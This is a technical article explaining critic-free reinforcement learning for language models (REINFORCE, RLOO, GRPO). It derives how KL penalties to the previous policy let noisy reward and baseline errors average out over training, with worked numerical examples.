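# Error averaging in critic-free reinforcement learning for language models

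## Reinforcement learning for language models without a critic

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, scoring its actions and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, for instance to make a model follow instructions or solve problems in mathematics and programming. For several years the usual method trained two networks side by side, the language model and a *critic*, which predicts the score a response will earn. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes a shift since then towards critic-free methods, which draw several responses to the same prompt and compare their scores.

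### Policies and rewards

A language model receives a text, the prompt $x$, and writes another, the response $y$. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already on the page, and a random draw picks one. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response:

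$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The model defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, called a *policy* in reinforcement learning and written $\pi$. Training changes the policy by adjusting the network's parameters $\theta$. We write $\pi_k$ for the policy after $k$ updates.

A *reward* $r(x,y)$ is a number that scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the policy is trained to raise the average reward of its responses. In early work, the reward came from a *learned reward model*. People compared responses to the same prompt, and a separate network learned to score the preferred response higher. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers picked the best of four responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used the same general kind of reward model to train OpenAI's InstructGPT.

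For mathematics and code, a simpler *answer checker* can assign the reward. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) assign a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. For programs, the checker can run tests, as Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. Where no single answer is right, a *sampled language-model judge* can provide the score. This is another language model that reads the response, perhaps alongside a grading rubric, and writes a verdict. Because the judge also draws its tokens at random, it may give the same response different grades.

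### What a critic does, and why some methods drop it

The oldest way to learn from such scores is REINFORCE. It samples a response, computes the gradient of the response's log-probability (the direction in parameter space that would make the response more likely), and moves the parameters along that direction in proportion to the reward. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this rule never makes a sampled response less likely. It only raises some responses more than others, so the result depends heavily on which responses were sampled. Practitioners therefore subtract a *baseline* $b$, an estimate of the expected reward on the prompt, from the reward $r$ to get the *advantage*, $A=r-b$. The update then makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

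PPO (proximal policy optimization), for years the standard method for language models, gets its baseline from the critic. The critic predicts the final reward from the prompt and the part of the response written so far, which gives a separate baseline at every token. If the prediction falls from 0.8 to 0.3 after one line of a proof, PPO can penalize the tokens in that line, even though the reward arrives only at the end. PPO also commonly uses *bootstrapping*, which evaluates a token using the critic's prediction at a later token in place of the reward still to come. This reduces the effect of luck in single outcomes, but Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, point out that training targets built this way can inherit the critic's errors.

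The critic also takes up a lot of memory. PPO can require four models in memory at once: the policy being trained, a reference copy, the reward model and the critic (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, *Back to Basics*, 2024). The critic is typically about as large as the policy, according to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO. It is also hard to train, because usually only the last token carries a reward, while the critic has to be accurate at every token.

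Ahmadian and colleagues trained language models on human preferences without a critic, using RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), an estimator that Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019. RLOO samples several responses per prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. On a summarization dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge, RLOO with four responses per prompt beat the reference summaries 77.9 percent of the time, against 67.6 percent for PPO. On a dialogue dataset with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rates were 64.1 percent for RLOO and 32.0 percent for PPO. But the PPO model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for the RLOO model's, so part of that gap may come from a PPO run that went wrong rather than from the critic.

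GRPO (group relative policy optimization) uses the same idea with a slightly different baseline and a few additions. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question.

Methods that use a critic can still be competitive. Qi and colleagues report that a carefully built critic with one response per prompt matched or exceeded a group-based method with 16 responses per prompt, when both used the same total number of responses per update. Venkatraman and colleagues found that critics were competitive when given information hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution.

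### The update, and a group of four

The responses that a critic-free method samples for one prompt in one update form a *group*. With $G$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ and rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the basic policy-gradient update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each $A_i$ counts as a fixed number, and every token of response $i$ shares it. A real update averages this expression over many prompts.

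Three formulas for $A_i$ are in common use. The *group-mean* advantage subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the response under judgement:

$$A_i^{\text{mean}}=r_i-\bar r,\qquad \bar r=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j$$

The *leave-one-out* advantage of RLOO subtracts the average of the other $G-1$ rewards:

$$A_i^{\text{LOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

GRPO in its original form takes the group-mean advantage and divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives the *normalized* advantage:

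$$A_i^{\text{norm}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a plain-language guide to this kind of training, includes an example in which the model answers one mathematics question four times and the checker returns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The group mean is 1/2. For a correct response, the other three rewards are 0, 0 and 1, so its leave-one-out baseline is 1/3. For a wrong response, the other three are 1, 0 and 1, so its baseline is 2/3. Every reward is exactly 1/2 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 1/2.

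| Formula | Baseline, correct response | Baseline, wrong response | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 1/2 | 1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Leave-one-out | 1/3 | 2/3 | +2/3 | −2/3 |
| Normalized | 1/2 | 1/2 | +1 | −1 |

All three formulas give advantages with the same signs here, but on different scales. Venkatraman and colleagues show that the group-mean advantage always equals exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out advantage, which in this example gives $\tfrac34\times\tfrac23=\tfrac12$. The normalized values depend on the convention for computing the standard deviation. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.58 and advantages of ±0.87.

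If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing to the update. The normalized formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations such as the one in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator. Some later variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, leave out the division.

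### One response as one action

A *bandit* problem, named after the slot machine, is the simplest setting in reinforcement learning. The player picks an arm, receives a payoff, and the round ends. In a *contextual* bandit, the player sees some information before choosing. Training a language model on single responses is close to a contextual bandit problem in which the prompt is the context, the entire response is the action, and the score is the payoff.

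Ahmadian and colleagues explain why the reduction is legitimate. Each new state is just the old text with the chosen token appended, so nothing outside the model adds randomness as the response is written, and reward arrives only at the end. An algorithm can therefore skip the intermediate states and adjust the probability of the response as a whole. It does not have to predict the value of an unfinished response, so no error in such a prediction can pass from one token to the one before it.

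This is the *near-bandit setting*. It is only "near" because the model still generates tokens one by one, and many implementations apply parts of the update token by token. InstructGPT, for example, was trained using PPO with a critic, in what its paper describes as a "bandit environment". The setting also assumes a single final score. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant with a separate reward at the end of each reasoning step, which makes the steps matter individually again.

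A one-step description does not fit agents that use tools over several turns. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model reads a goal and a first observation, reasons, and issues an action such as a tool call. The environment then returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats until a reward arrives at the end of the episode. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, makes the same distinction. It describes conventional training as a one-step decision problem, whereas an agent passes through many states, and each new state depends probabilistically on the previous state and action. For example, the same web search may return different pages on different days. A whole interaction can still receive one reward and be compared with others in a group, but part of the text comes from outside the policy, and part of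 the reward depends on events that the policy does not control.

### Limits on how far the policy moves

A handful of responses is thin evidence, and a large step on thin evidence can damage a policy that took enormous effort to train. Most methods therefore hold the new policy close to some earlier one. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over responses it is

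$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

that is, the average, over responses drawn from $p$, of the log of how much likelier $p$ makes them than $q$ does. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. If a policy splits its probability evenly between two responses and then moves to 80 and 20 percent, the divergence of the new policy from the old is about 0.19, and that of the old from the new about 0.22.

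A *proximal KL penalty* measures the distance from the previous policy. For each prompt, the next policy solves

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

and a larger coefficient $\lambda$ means a smaller step. The point of comparison moves along with training, so the policy can travel far in the end, in short stages. The developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2, two large language models, trained them with an approximation to this update, which Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*.

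A *reference KL penalty* measures the distance from a policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that stays put, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL penalty goes back at least to the 2019 paper on human preferences. InstructGPT's training used it to limit overoptimization of the reward model, where text earns high scores without being better. RLOO subtracts the penalty, $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, from each response's reward. GRPO instead adds it to the training objective as a separate term, with $\beta=0.04$ in *DeepSeekMath*. Many projects that train on checkable answers now omit KL penalties, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

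*Ratio clipping*, which GRPO took over from PPO, works without any divergence. Developers often take several gradient steps on one batch of responses, and after the first step the policy is no longer the $\pi_k$ that generated them. Let $\rho_i=\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)/\pi_k(y_i\mid x)$ be the ratio of new to old probability. The clipped objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A_i\Big)$$

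where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the interval from $1-\delta$ to $1+\delta$ with the nearer endpoint. Take $\delta=0.2$. For a response with a positive advantage, the objective rises as its probability grows, up to 1.2 times the old value, and is flat from there on. For a negative advantage it rises as the probability shrinks, down to 0.8 times the old value, and then flattens. Clipping thus removes the incentive to go further in the direction the advantage favours. PPO and the original GRPO apply the formula to each token's ratio, while *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* states it, as here, for whole responses.

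### Do the errors cancel?

Each update of this kind relies on imperfect estimates, and training consists of many such updates. In the standard theory of approximate reinforcement learning, the guarantee on the final policy worsens with a weighted sum of the sizes of the errors, so an overestimate at one update and an underestimate at the next both count against it. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues, 2020) proved that with a proximal KL penalty the guarantee can depend instead on the size of the average error, in which case opposite errors cancel. The theorem covers methods that learn a value function, the quantity a critic estimates, so it leaves open whether errors also cancel in RLOO and GRPO, which don't learn one. Errors in these two methods come from noisy rewards, from sampling only a few responses, and from baselines computed from those same responses.

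## Why a KL penalty to the previous policy averages errors

Under a proximal KL penalty, every score that has ever entered training leaves a lasting mark on the policy. This follows from the exact solution of a single update. For one prompt, the policy that maximizes expected reward minus $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$ is

$$\pi_{k+1}(y)=\frac{\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_k(y')\,e^{r(y')/\lambda}}$$

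The update multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one. This is called a *mirror-descent step*, after a general optimization method. Suppose a policy gives two responses probability 1/2 each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\lambda=1$. The step multiplies the odds of the better response by $e\approx2.72$, so its probability rises to 0.73. With $\lambda=10$, it rises only to 0.52.

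### The policy as a sum of past estimates

Vieillard and colleagues work in the general setting of reinforcement learning, where an agent moves through a series of states and acts in each. There the reward in the formula gives way to an estimated *action value* $q_k(s,a)$, the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Substituting the formula into itself gives

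$$\pi_{k+1}\;\propto\;\pi_k\,e^{q_k/\lambda}\;\propto\;\pi_{k-1}\,e^{(q_{k-1}+q_k)/\lambda}\;\propto\;\cdots\;\propto\;\pi_0\exp\Big(\frac1\lambda\sum_{j=0}^{k}q_j\Big)$$

With the penalty, the policy is a softmax (exponentiate, then normalize) of the sum of all past value estimates, regardless of how they were obtained. If each estimate is the true value plus an error, the exponent contains the sum of the signed errors, so an overestimate at one update offsets an underestimate at another. An agent trained without the penalty takes the action with the highest latest estimate, so earlier errors cannot offset the latest one.

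The sum is also $k+1$ times the average estimate. A single mirror-descent step from $\pi_0$, using the average estimate and a penalty of $\lambda/(k+1)$, would therefore produce the same policy as the $k+1$ updates. As training goes on, the average gets more accurate and the penalty shrinks, so the policy puts more probability where the average is highest.

### Two bounds side by side

The theorem concerns *value iteration*, which alternates between two operations. One is the policy step above. The other refreshes the value estimates by looking one step ahead, adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. The error $\epsilon_j$ is whatever goes wrong in the $j$-th refresh. Write $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ for the largest absolute value over all states and actions, $q_*$ for the action values of the best policy, and $q_{\pi_k}$ for those of the policy after $k$ updates. With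 the KL penalty, Vieillard and colleagues prove

$$\|q_*-q_{\pi_k}\|_\infty\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big\|\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\epsilon_j\Big\|_\infty+\frac{4}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{r_{\max}+\lambda\ln|\mathcal A|}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions. The standard result without the penalty is

$$\|q_*-q_{\pi_k}\|_\infty\le\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big((1-\gamma)\sum_{j=1}^{k}\gamma^{k-j}\|\epsilon_j\|_\infty\Big)+\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^k\,\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

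With the KL penalty, the bound takes the norm of the average error, so errors of opposite sign can cancel, whereas the standard bound takes the norm of each error before summing. The *horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. It multiplies the errors once in the penalized bound and twice in the standard one.

With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10 for any policy. If every error has size 0.1, the error part of the standard bound tends to 18, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds 10. With the KL penalty, the error part is at most 2, and it is zero after every even number of updates if the errors alternate between $+0.1$ and $-0.1$.

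The penalty slows training. The last term of each bound measures the remaining influence of the starting point, and it shrinks like $1/k$ with the penalty but like $\gamma^k$ without it. In the same example, with four actions and $\lambda=1$, that term is still about 9.5 after 100 updates, compared with 0.005 without the penalty. KL regularization therefore helps when errors, rather than slow progress, limit training.

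### When the average error vanishes

The average of many errors goes to zero only if the errors meet some condition. The condition Vieillard and colleagues give is that the errors form a *martingale difference sequence*, meaning that the expected value of $\epsilon_k$ is zero given everything that happened before update $k$. This is weaker than independence because later errors can depend on earlier ones. For example, a trainer might find the early scores too noisy and start averaging four verdicts per response instead of using one. Later errors are then smaller, but their mean is still zero, so the law of large numbers still applies as long as the errors stay bounded. An error that meets the condition is a *fresh* error. A judge that overrates the same response every time makes a persistent error, which averaging does not remove.

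Vieillard and colleagues compared value iteration with and without the KL penalty on 100 small random decision problems with 30 states, four actions and $\gamma=0.9$. The algorithm sampled one transition for each state and action at every iteration, so the errors were fresh each time. Over 800 iterations, only the version with the penalty converged. Larger values of $\lambda$ slowed convergence but made it a little steadier, which the bound does not explain.

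The theorem has acknowledged limits. It describes how errors spread through training, but not how large they are. It covers refreshes that look one step ahead, but not the multi-step returns that many practical methods use. It also assumes that the algorithm carries out the policy step exactly. Nobody can do that with a neural network, because no simple change to the parameters multiplies every probability by the right factor. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) describes the usual substitute, which is to take gradient steps on the penalized objective with data from the latest iteration.

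Vieillard and colleagues also tested neural-network versions on a pole-balancing task and several Atari games. Many of these beat DQN, a standard value-learning method, over a wide range of settings. But the value estimates and most of the policy steps were both approximate, so a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper suggested keeping the policy step exact to find out which approximation caused the effects.

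### The same result for a single response

The near-bandit setting has no next state, which corresponds to $\gamma=0$, and the theorem is trivial in that case. The theorem compares action values, meaning the reward for taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. Since nothing comes afterwards, the value of a response is its reward, whatever the policy. So $q_*$ and $q_{\pi_k}$ are identical, and the theorem bounds a difference that is always zero.

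The useful quantity to bound is the loss in expected reward, $r(y^*)-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_k}[r(y)]$, where $r(y)$ is the true reward of a response and $y^*$ is the best response. An inequality that Vieillard and colleagues use in their proof also holds here, and a bound on this loss follows from it in a few lines.

Fix a prompt, and let update $j$ use the noisy reward $r(y)+\epsilon_j(y)$. For now, assume that every response gets a score at every update. Write $\bar\epsilon_k(y)=\frac1k\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\epsilon_j(y)$ for the average error on response $y$. Unrolling $k$ mirror-descent steps gives

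$$\pi_k(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\exp\Big(\frac{k}{\lambda}\big(r(y)+\bar\epsilon_k(y)\big)\Big)$$

This is the exact solution of one penalized problem, so $\pi_k$ maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)+\bar\epsilon_k(y)\big]-\frac{\lambda}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

over all policies $\pi$. In particular, it does at least as well as the policy that always answers $y^*$, whose divergence from $\pi_0$ is $\log(1/\pi_0(y^*))$:

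$$\mathbb E_{\pi_k}[r+\bar\epsilon_k]-\frac{\lambda}{k}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_0)\;\ge\;r(y^*)+\bar\epsilon_k(y^*)-\frac{\lambda}{k}\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*)}$$

Now rearrange. The divergence on the left is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true, and neither of the two remaining error terms can exceed $\|\bar\epsilon_k\|_\infty$ in size:

$$r(y^*)-\mathbb E_{\pi_k}[r]\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{k}\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*)}+2\,\|\bar\epsilon_k\|_\infty$$

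So errors still average out without a critic, at least in this idealized case. The bound no longer depends on the horizon, and the errors again enter it through their average. Without the penalty, the policy would choose whichever response scored highest in the latest round, and the corresponding bound would be $2\|\epsilon_{k-1}\|_\infty$, no matter how long training had lasted.

The term $\frac\lambda k\log(1/\pi_0(y^*))$ is larger when the starting policy rarely gives the best response. In *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a similar term, the log of one over the probability of the best action, bounds the loss from a single mirror-descent step. In *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which is about training language models for hard problems, the corresponding term is $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)$, where $\mu$ can be any comparison policy.

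The freedom to choose $\mu$ matters for language models because any particular thousand-token response has a tiny probability. Suppose many correct responses share the highest reward, and the starting model produces a correct response with probability $p$. Let $\mu$ be the starting model restricted to correct responses. Its divergence from $\pi_0$ is $\log(1/p)$, so the divergence term is $6.9\,\lambda/k$ for a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts.

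An error that is the same for every response has no effect, since normalization removes it. If a judge scores every response 0.1 too low at one update, the resulting policy is the same as it would have been without the error.

### Signal and noise

The bound leaves it unclear what cancellation looks like inside the policy. For two responses $a$ and $b$, the log-odds after $k$ updates are

$$\log\frac{\pi_k(a)}{\pi_k(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}+\frac{k}{\lambda}\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)+\frac1\lambda\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\big(\epsilon_j(a)-\epsilon_j(b)\big)$$

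The true difference in reward adds the same amount at every update, so after $k$ updates the signal has grown in proportion to $k$. If the errors are independent and have constant spread, the standard deviation of the accumulated noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt k$, so the noise relative to the signal falls like $1/\sqrt k$.

Suppose a judge accepts response $a$ with probability 0.6 and response $b$ with probability 0.4. It scores both at every update, each verdict is independent, and the policy starts with equal odds. Each update adds 0.2 points to the lead of $a$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.24+0.24}\approx0.69$. After 10 updates, the expected lead is 2 points with a standard deviation of 2.19, and a normal approximation gives a probability of about 0.18 that $b$ leads. (An exact count gives 0.13 that $b$ is strictly ahead and 0.12 for a tie.) After 100 updates,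 the expected lead is 20 points with a standard deviation of 6.9, and the approximate probability that $b$ leads is 0.002.

Without the penalty, the policy would follow only the latest pair of verdicts, which favour the wrong response, $b$, in 16 percent of rounds and tie in 48 percent. If a coin flip decides the ties, the policy picks $b$ 40 percent of the time, and this rate does not fall with more updates.

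The coefficient $\lambda$ does not affect which response leads, because it divides signal and noise alike. It determines how strongly the policy acts on the lead:

| $\lambda$ | Updates | Log-odds of $a$ (mean ± one standard deviation) | Probability of $a$ over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 ± 2.2 | 0.45 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.0 ± 0.7 | 0.79 to 0.94 |

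With $\lambda=10$ the policy needs ten times as many updates to reach the same average log-odds, but the noise at that point is less than a third as large. This would explain the steadier behaviour that Vieillard and colleagues saw at larger $\lambda$.

When the starting odds are unequal, $\lambda$ also determines how much evidence is needed to overturn them. If the model begins by producing $b$ a hundred times as often as $a$, then $a$ needs a lead of $\lambda\log 100\approx4.6\lambda$ points before the two are equally likely. At 0.2 points per update, that takes about 23 updates on average with $\lambda=1$ and 230 with $\lambda=10$.

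### The price of a worst-case norm

In the example with two responses, the bound holds but is loose. After 100 updates with $\lambda=1$, the average error on each response is typically about 0.05, so the bound on the loss is around 0.1, while the actual expected loss is below 0.001. The bound gets much looser with realistic numbers of responses, because $\|\bar\epsilon_k\|_\infty$ is the largest average error on *any* response.

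Consider responses of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are $N=10^{5000}$ of them, nearly all gibberish. If each score carries independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma=0.5$, the standard estimate for the largest average error after $k$ scorings is $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N/k}$. Here $\ln N\approx11{,}513$, and to bring the largest average error down to 0.1 takes

$$k=\frac{2\sigma^2\ln N}{0.1^2}\approx576{,}000$$

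scorings of every response. Even then the bound on the loss is 0.2, because the norm enters twice.

Most of this cost is an artefact of the proof. The derivation threw away the term $-\frac\lambda k\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which limits how far the policy can move towards responses that merely got lucky. For any policy, and so for $\pi_k$,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_k}[\bar\epsilon_k]-\frac\lambda k\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_0)\;\le\;\frac\lambda k\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_0}\Big[e^{k\bar\epsilon_k(y)/\lambda}\Big]$$

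since the right-hand side is the maximum of the left over all policies. Suppose the errors are fresh and their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, which holds with $\sigma=0.5$ for any score between 0 and 1. Averaging over the noise then gives

$$\text{expected loss}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{k}\log\frac1{\pi_0(y^*)}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

The number of possible responses no longer appears in the bound. As before, $p$ can replace $\pi_0(y^*)$ when many correct responses share the highest reward. If a model initially solves the problem once in a thousand attempts and $\lambda=2.5$, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 345 updates. The argument in *Reuse your FLOPs* instead adds up the progress towards the comparison policy at each update, which gives a bound of the same form. That bound applies to the average performance of the policies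 over all updates instead of the performance of the last policy.

For a fixed $\lambda$, the new bound never falls below $\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$, however many updates are made. The cruder bound has no such limit, but it becomes informative only after an extremely large number of updates. Both bounds are valid, so the smaller one applies at any point. Both assume that every response is scored at every update, whereas real training scores only a small sample.

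### Measurements in systems with a critic

*StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) runs the experiment that the NeurIPS reviewer had in mind, with an exact policy step and approximate values. It stores frozen copies of the last $M$ value networks and computes the policy directly from their weighted sum, so the policy step needs no gradient descent. Its proof needs the KL penalty only in the policy step, whereas the 2020 proof also needs it in the value refresh. The new proof also covers *policy iteration*, which estimates the full value of each policy instead of looking one step ahead.

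On five small video games, with 20 runs per game, average performance rose almost steadily with $M$, and at 300 copies it was almost the same as when every copy was kept. Two methods that approximate the same update by training a separate policy network performed better than $M=1$, where the KL penalty disappears, but worse than $M=50$. An inexact policy step therefore seems to lose much of the benefit, which matters for language models because their policy steps are all inexact. But a longer memory also makes the policy change more slowly, which could help for reasons unrelated to errors.

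Davey and colleagues therefore measured the errors directly, on versions of two classic control tasks small enough for a computer to find the exact action values. At each iteration they trained a neural network for 5,000 gradient steps, subtracted the exact values from its estimates, and compared the largest entry of the averaged errors with that of the latest error. Over 50 runs, the averaged error fell below the latest one as training went on.

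Each value network started from the previous one, and successive training sets can overlap, so an error at one iteration tends to recur at the next. Davey and colleagues warn that it was unclear beforehand whether such errors would cancel at all. On two simple tasks, they partly did. Training without a critic does not have this source of correlation between errors, because there is no value network to carry an error forward.

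### Should every update count equally?

With a constant $\lambda$, the errors from the first update and the thousandth have the same weight in the average. Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021), in *Geometric Value Iteration*, object that errors are typically larger early in learning, so that equal weights let a few bad updates dominate. They prove a version of the theorem in which $\lambda_j$ can change from update to update, and the plain average becomes

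$$\frac{\sum_j\epsilon_j/\lambda_j}{\sum_j1/\lambda_j}$$

A large penalty at a bad update thus gives that update's error less weight. Their algorithm raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the size of the current error and then lets it decay gradually, because abrupt changes also worsen the bound.

They tested it on small mazes with an artificial error. The error was zero at most steps, but at every hundredth step it was drawn at random between 0 and 100. The adaptive method came close to the optimum in about 50 steps and stayed there. A constant $\lambda$ of 50 took around 1,000 steps to get similarly close, and a constant $\lambda$ of 30 was faster but kept oscillating. The comparison favours the adaptive method somewhat, because Kitamura and colleagues tuned its settings for the best result and the artificial error is the kind it handles well. With neural networks, where the true error is unknown,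 they used the largest difference between the network's predictions and its training targets instead. Learning was more stable on two of three control tasks.

The objection is weaker without a critic. A value network makes large errors early on because it has not learned much yet. If the judge stays the same, its verdict on a given response is as noisy at the first update as at the last. When errors have equal variance, the plain average is the most accurate one.

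Adapting the weight to the error can introduce bias. Suppose a judge accepts a response 10 percent of the time. Its error is $+0.9$ when it accepts and $-0.1$ when it rejects, which averages to zero. If each verdict is weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its error, a rejection counts nine times as much as an acceptance. The weighted errors then no longer average to zero, and the weighted average of the verdicts settles near 0.012 instead of 0.1. A trainer can avoid this bias by fixing the weight before seeing the verdict, for instance from the known spread of the judge's verdicts.

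## What goes into the error of one critic-free update

An exact mirror-descent step needs a score for every possible response, but a real update has scores for only $G$ of them. To compare the two, one can spread the $G$ advantages over all responses. Chen and colleagues do this for single tokens, and for whole responses the same formula reads

$$\hat A_k(y)=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\mathbf 1\{y_i=y\}}{\pi_k(y)}\,A_i$$

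where $\mathbf 1\{y_i=y\}$ is 1 if the $i$-th sampled response is $y$ and 0 otherwise. A response outside the group gets zero. A response in the group gets its advantage divided by its own probability, which makes up for all the groups in which it doesn't appear. The idealized update is then a mirror-descent step with $\hat A_k(y)$ in place of the reward.

Let $r_i=r(y_i)+\xi_i$ be the observed reward, with noise $\xi_i$, and let $v_k$ be the average true reward under $\pi_k$, which is the baseline a perfect critic would supply. With baseline $b_i$ and divisor $s$ (equal to 1 if there is no normalization), the advantage is

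$$A_i=\underbrace{r(y_i)-v_k}_{\text{true advantage}}+\underbrace{\xi_i}_{\text{reward noise}}-\underbrace{(b_i-v_k)}_{\text{baseline noise}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac1s-1\Big)(r_i-b_i)}_{\text{normalization}}$$

Three parts of the error are visible here. The fourth is sampling error, which remains even with perfect advantages because the update uses only $G$ of the responses the model could produce.

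For errors to average out over many updates, each part of the error must have a mean of zero given everything that happened before the update. A nonzero mean is also harmless if it is the same for all responses, because renormalization removes it. The variance affects how many updates the averaging takes.

### Sampled responses and noisy scores

Sampling adds variance to each update but no bias. Suppose a response has probability 0.01 and a true advantage of 0.5, and the group has eight responses. In about 92 percent of groups the response is absent, and its estimated advantage is zero. In nearly all the others it appears once, and the estimate is $0.5/(8\times0.01)=6.25$. Over all possible groups, the estimates average exactly 0.5. Their variance is large, and it is larger for rarer responses.

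Noise in the rewards has mean zero if the scorer's average verdict on each response equals the true reward. This holds automatically for a judge with random verdicts if the true reward is defined as the judge's average verdict. A checker that rejects the same correct answer every time because of its formatting introduces an error with nonzero mean.

The spread of rewards in a group comes from both sampling and reward noise. Let $V$ be the variance of the true rewards across responses from the policy, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. If half the responses are good, and a judge accepts good ones 90 percent of the time and bad ones 10 percent of the time, then $V=0.16$ and $\sigma^2=0.09$. The observed rewards have variance 0.25, the same as a fair coin flip, and you can't tell from one set of verdicts how much of that is noise.

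### What the baseline adds

A reward offset shared by all responses to a prompt cancels exactly in group-based advantages, as it does in the mirror-descent step. If a judge scores every response 0.1 too low, the group mean also falls by 0.1, and no advantage changes.

An error in the baseline alone is different, because it reaches only the sampled responses. If the baseline is 0.1 too low, every response in the group gets an extra push upwards at the expense of those outside it. Averaged over groups, the push has no effect as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response it applies to:

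$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) goes through this standard argument. A poor baseline of this kind adds variance but no bias.

The leave-one-out baseline meets the condition, since it uses only the other $G-1$ rewards and the policy draws each response independently. The group mean doesn't, because it contains $1/G$ of the response's own reward. The other rewards drop out by the argument above, which leaves

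$$\mathbb E\big[(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)\big]=\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)\nabla\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]$$

The expected gradient keeps its direction and shrinks by a factor of $1-1/G$. Leave-one-out removes the shrinkage.

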